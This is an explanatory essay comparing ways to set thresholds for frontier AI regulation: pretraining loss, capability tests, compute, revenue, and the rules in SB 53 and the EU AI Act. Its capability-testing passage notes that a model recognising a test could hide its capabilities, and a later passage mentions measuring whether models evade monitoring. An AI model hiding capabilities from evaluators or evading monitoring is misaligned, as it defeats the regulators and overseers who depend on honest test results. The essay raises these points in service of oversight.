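Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and better models have a lower loss. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 25%, its loss is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39, and its perplexity, e raised to the loss, is 4. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI.

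Unlike compute, pretraining loss reflects better algorithms, at least those that improve pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149.

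A legal limit on loss would therefore have missed the more capable model in both comparisons. It could also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new alignment and safety risks. Companies measure loss on different texts, so a regulator could not compare their figures until the companies agreed on a common text. Loss looks like a useful warning sign to add to compute thresholds, but a poor replacement for them.

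Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. They could identify a capable model trained with too little compute to cross a threshold, and exempt a less capable one that crossed it. But by the time results for a finished model are available, the developer has spent the money to train it, someone may have stolen it, and the company may already be using it to build the next one. Regulators can reduce this delay by testing partly trained versions, as long as developers have to tell them that training is under way, but something other than a capability test has to trigger that duty.

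The tests can also give false reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was on tests of behaviour, but a model that recognises a test could also hide its capabilities. Regulators who rely on capability tests will therefore need help from interpretability researchers, and the simple methods may be enough for some of this work.

Even if compute is a poor measure of danger, regulators can use it to choose which models to test, which takes less work than testing them all. In the example with 100 models, suppose that regulators give a quick test to the 30 models above the lower threshold. The test takes a tenth as much work as a full assessment, correctly flags the nine important models among the 30, and wrongly flags five others. The quick tests take as much work as three full assessments, and the 14 flagged models then get full assessments, so the total is equivalent to 17 full assessments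 instead of 30. Compared with the higher threshold, this takes the work of 11 more assessments and catches five more important models, or about two assessments for each additional important model.

Thresholds based on the developer avoid the problem of efficient training. Regulators can read a company's revenue from its accounts before it trains anything, and can hold the company responsible for all its models. Revenue also shows who can afford to comply. But it reflects last year's business. A new company with billions of dollars from investors may have no revenue, while a large retailer may have plenty without building any AI models. Spending on AI research would be a better guide, though companies would argue about which costs count. Neither threshold would cover a small group that trains a dangerous model cheaply, and algorithmic progress makes such groups more likely.

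Anthropic wants regulators to look beyond individual models, by combining tests of finished models with measures of whether those models can evade monitoring and how much they help build their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures address a danger that a threshold at release would miss, since a company could use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

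They are also the hardest to turn into law. Two companies could reasonably report different shares of research done by AI, depending on whether they counted hours, lines of code or ideas. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who could check its figures, but a regulator would need similar access at every large developer and staff who understand what they find. Such measures are better suited to supervising a handful of companies than to determining which ones the law should cover.

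### What the laws do

Lawmakers have mostly kept compute thresholds and added other criteria. SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

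The revenue test therefore narrows the group of companies with the heaviest duties, but it doesn't add any company that the compute threshold missed. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but a capable model below 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under the law. McCandlish's recommendation would fix much of this by changing one number. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes, which the legislature would still have to pass.

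The EU's AI Act is more flexible. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark performance and how many people and businesses use it. It can change the threshold itself without new legislation. The threshold thus covers most of the important models automatically, and officials can correct individual mistakes. To do so, they must first notice the model, which takes staff and information, and the correction may come after its release.

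Both laws are examples of amending a flawed rule. If California repealed its threshold because it misses some capable models, it would miss all of them until it had a replacement. Evidence like Kaplan's is a good reason to lower the number and add a way of catching exceptions. It would justify dropping compute only if regulators had another trigger they could apply before training. Revenue, the obvious candidate, misses a different group of dangerous models. Covering models that meet either the compute or the revenue threshold would catch more dangerous models than requiring both.

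International agreements have fewer alternatives. Under one proposal, Plan A, countries would publish their algorithmic advances, assuming that inspectors could monitor every chip cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worried that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon become dangerous. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan's designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, which Kaplan's statement does not settle.

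Inspectors searching for a secret military project can look for chips, power lines and cooling equipment. They cannot run capability tests on a model that a government is hiding, and the project has no revenue to track. If the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year, inspectors will have to search for ever smaller clusters, at growing cost, until the clusters are too small to find. Negotiators therefore have a reason to plan for a shorter agreement or to restrict the publication of algorithms, but inspectors still have nothing better to look for than the physical equipment.
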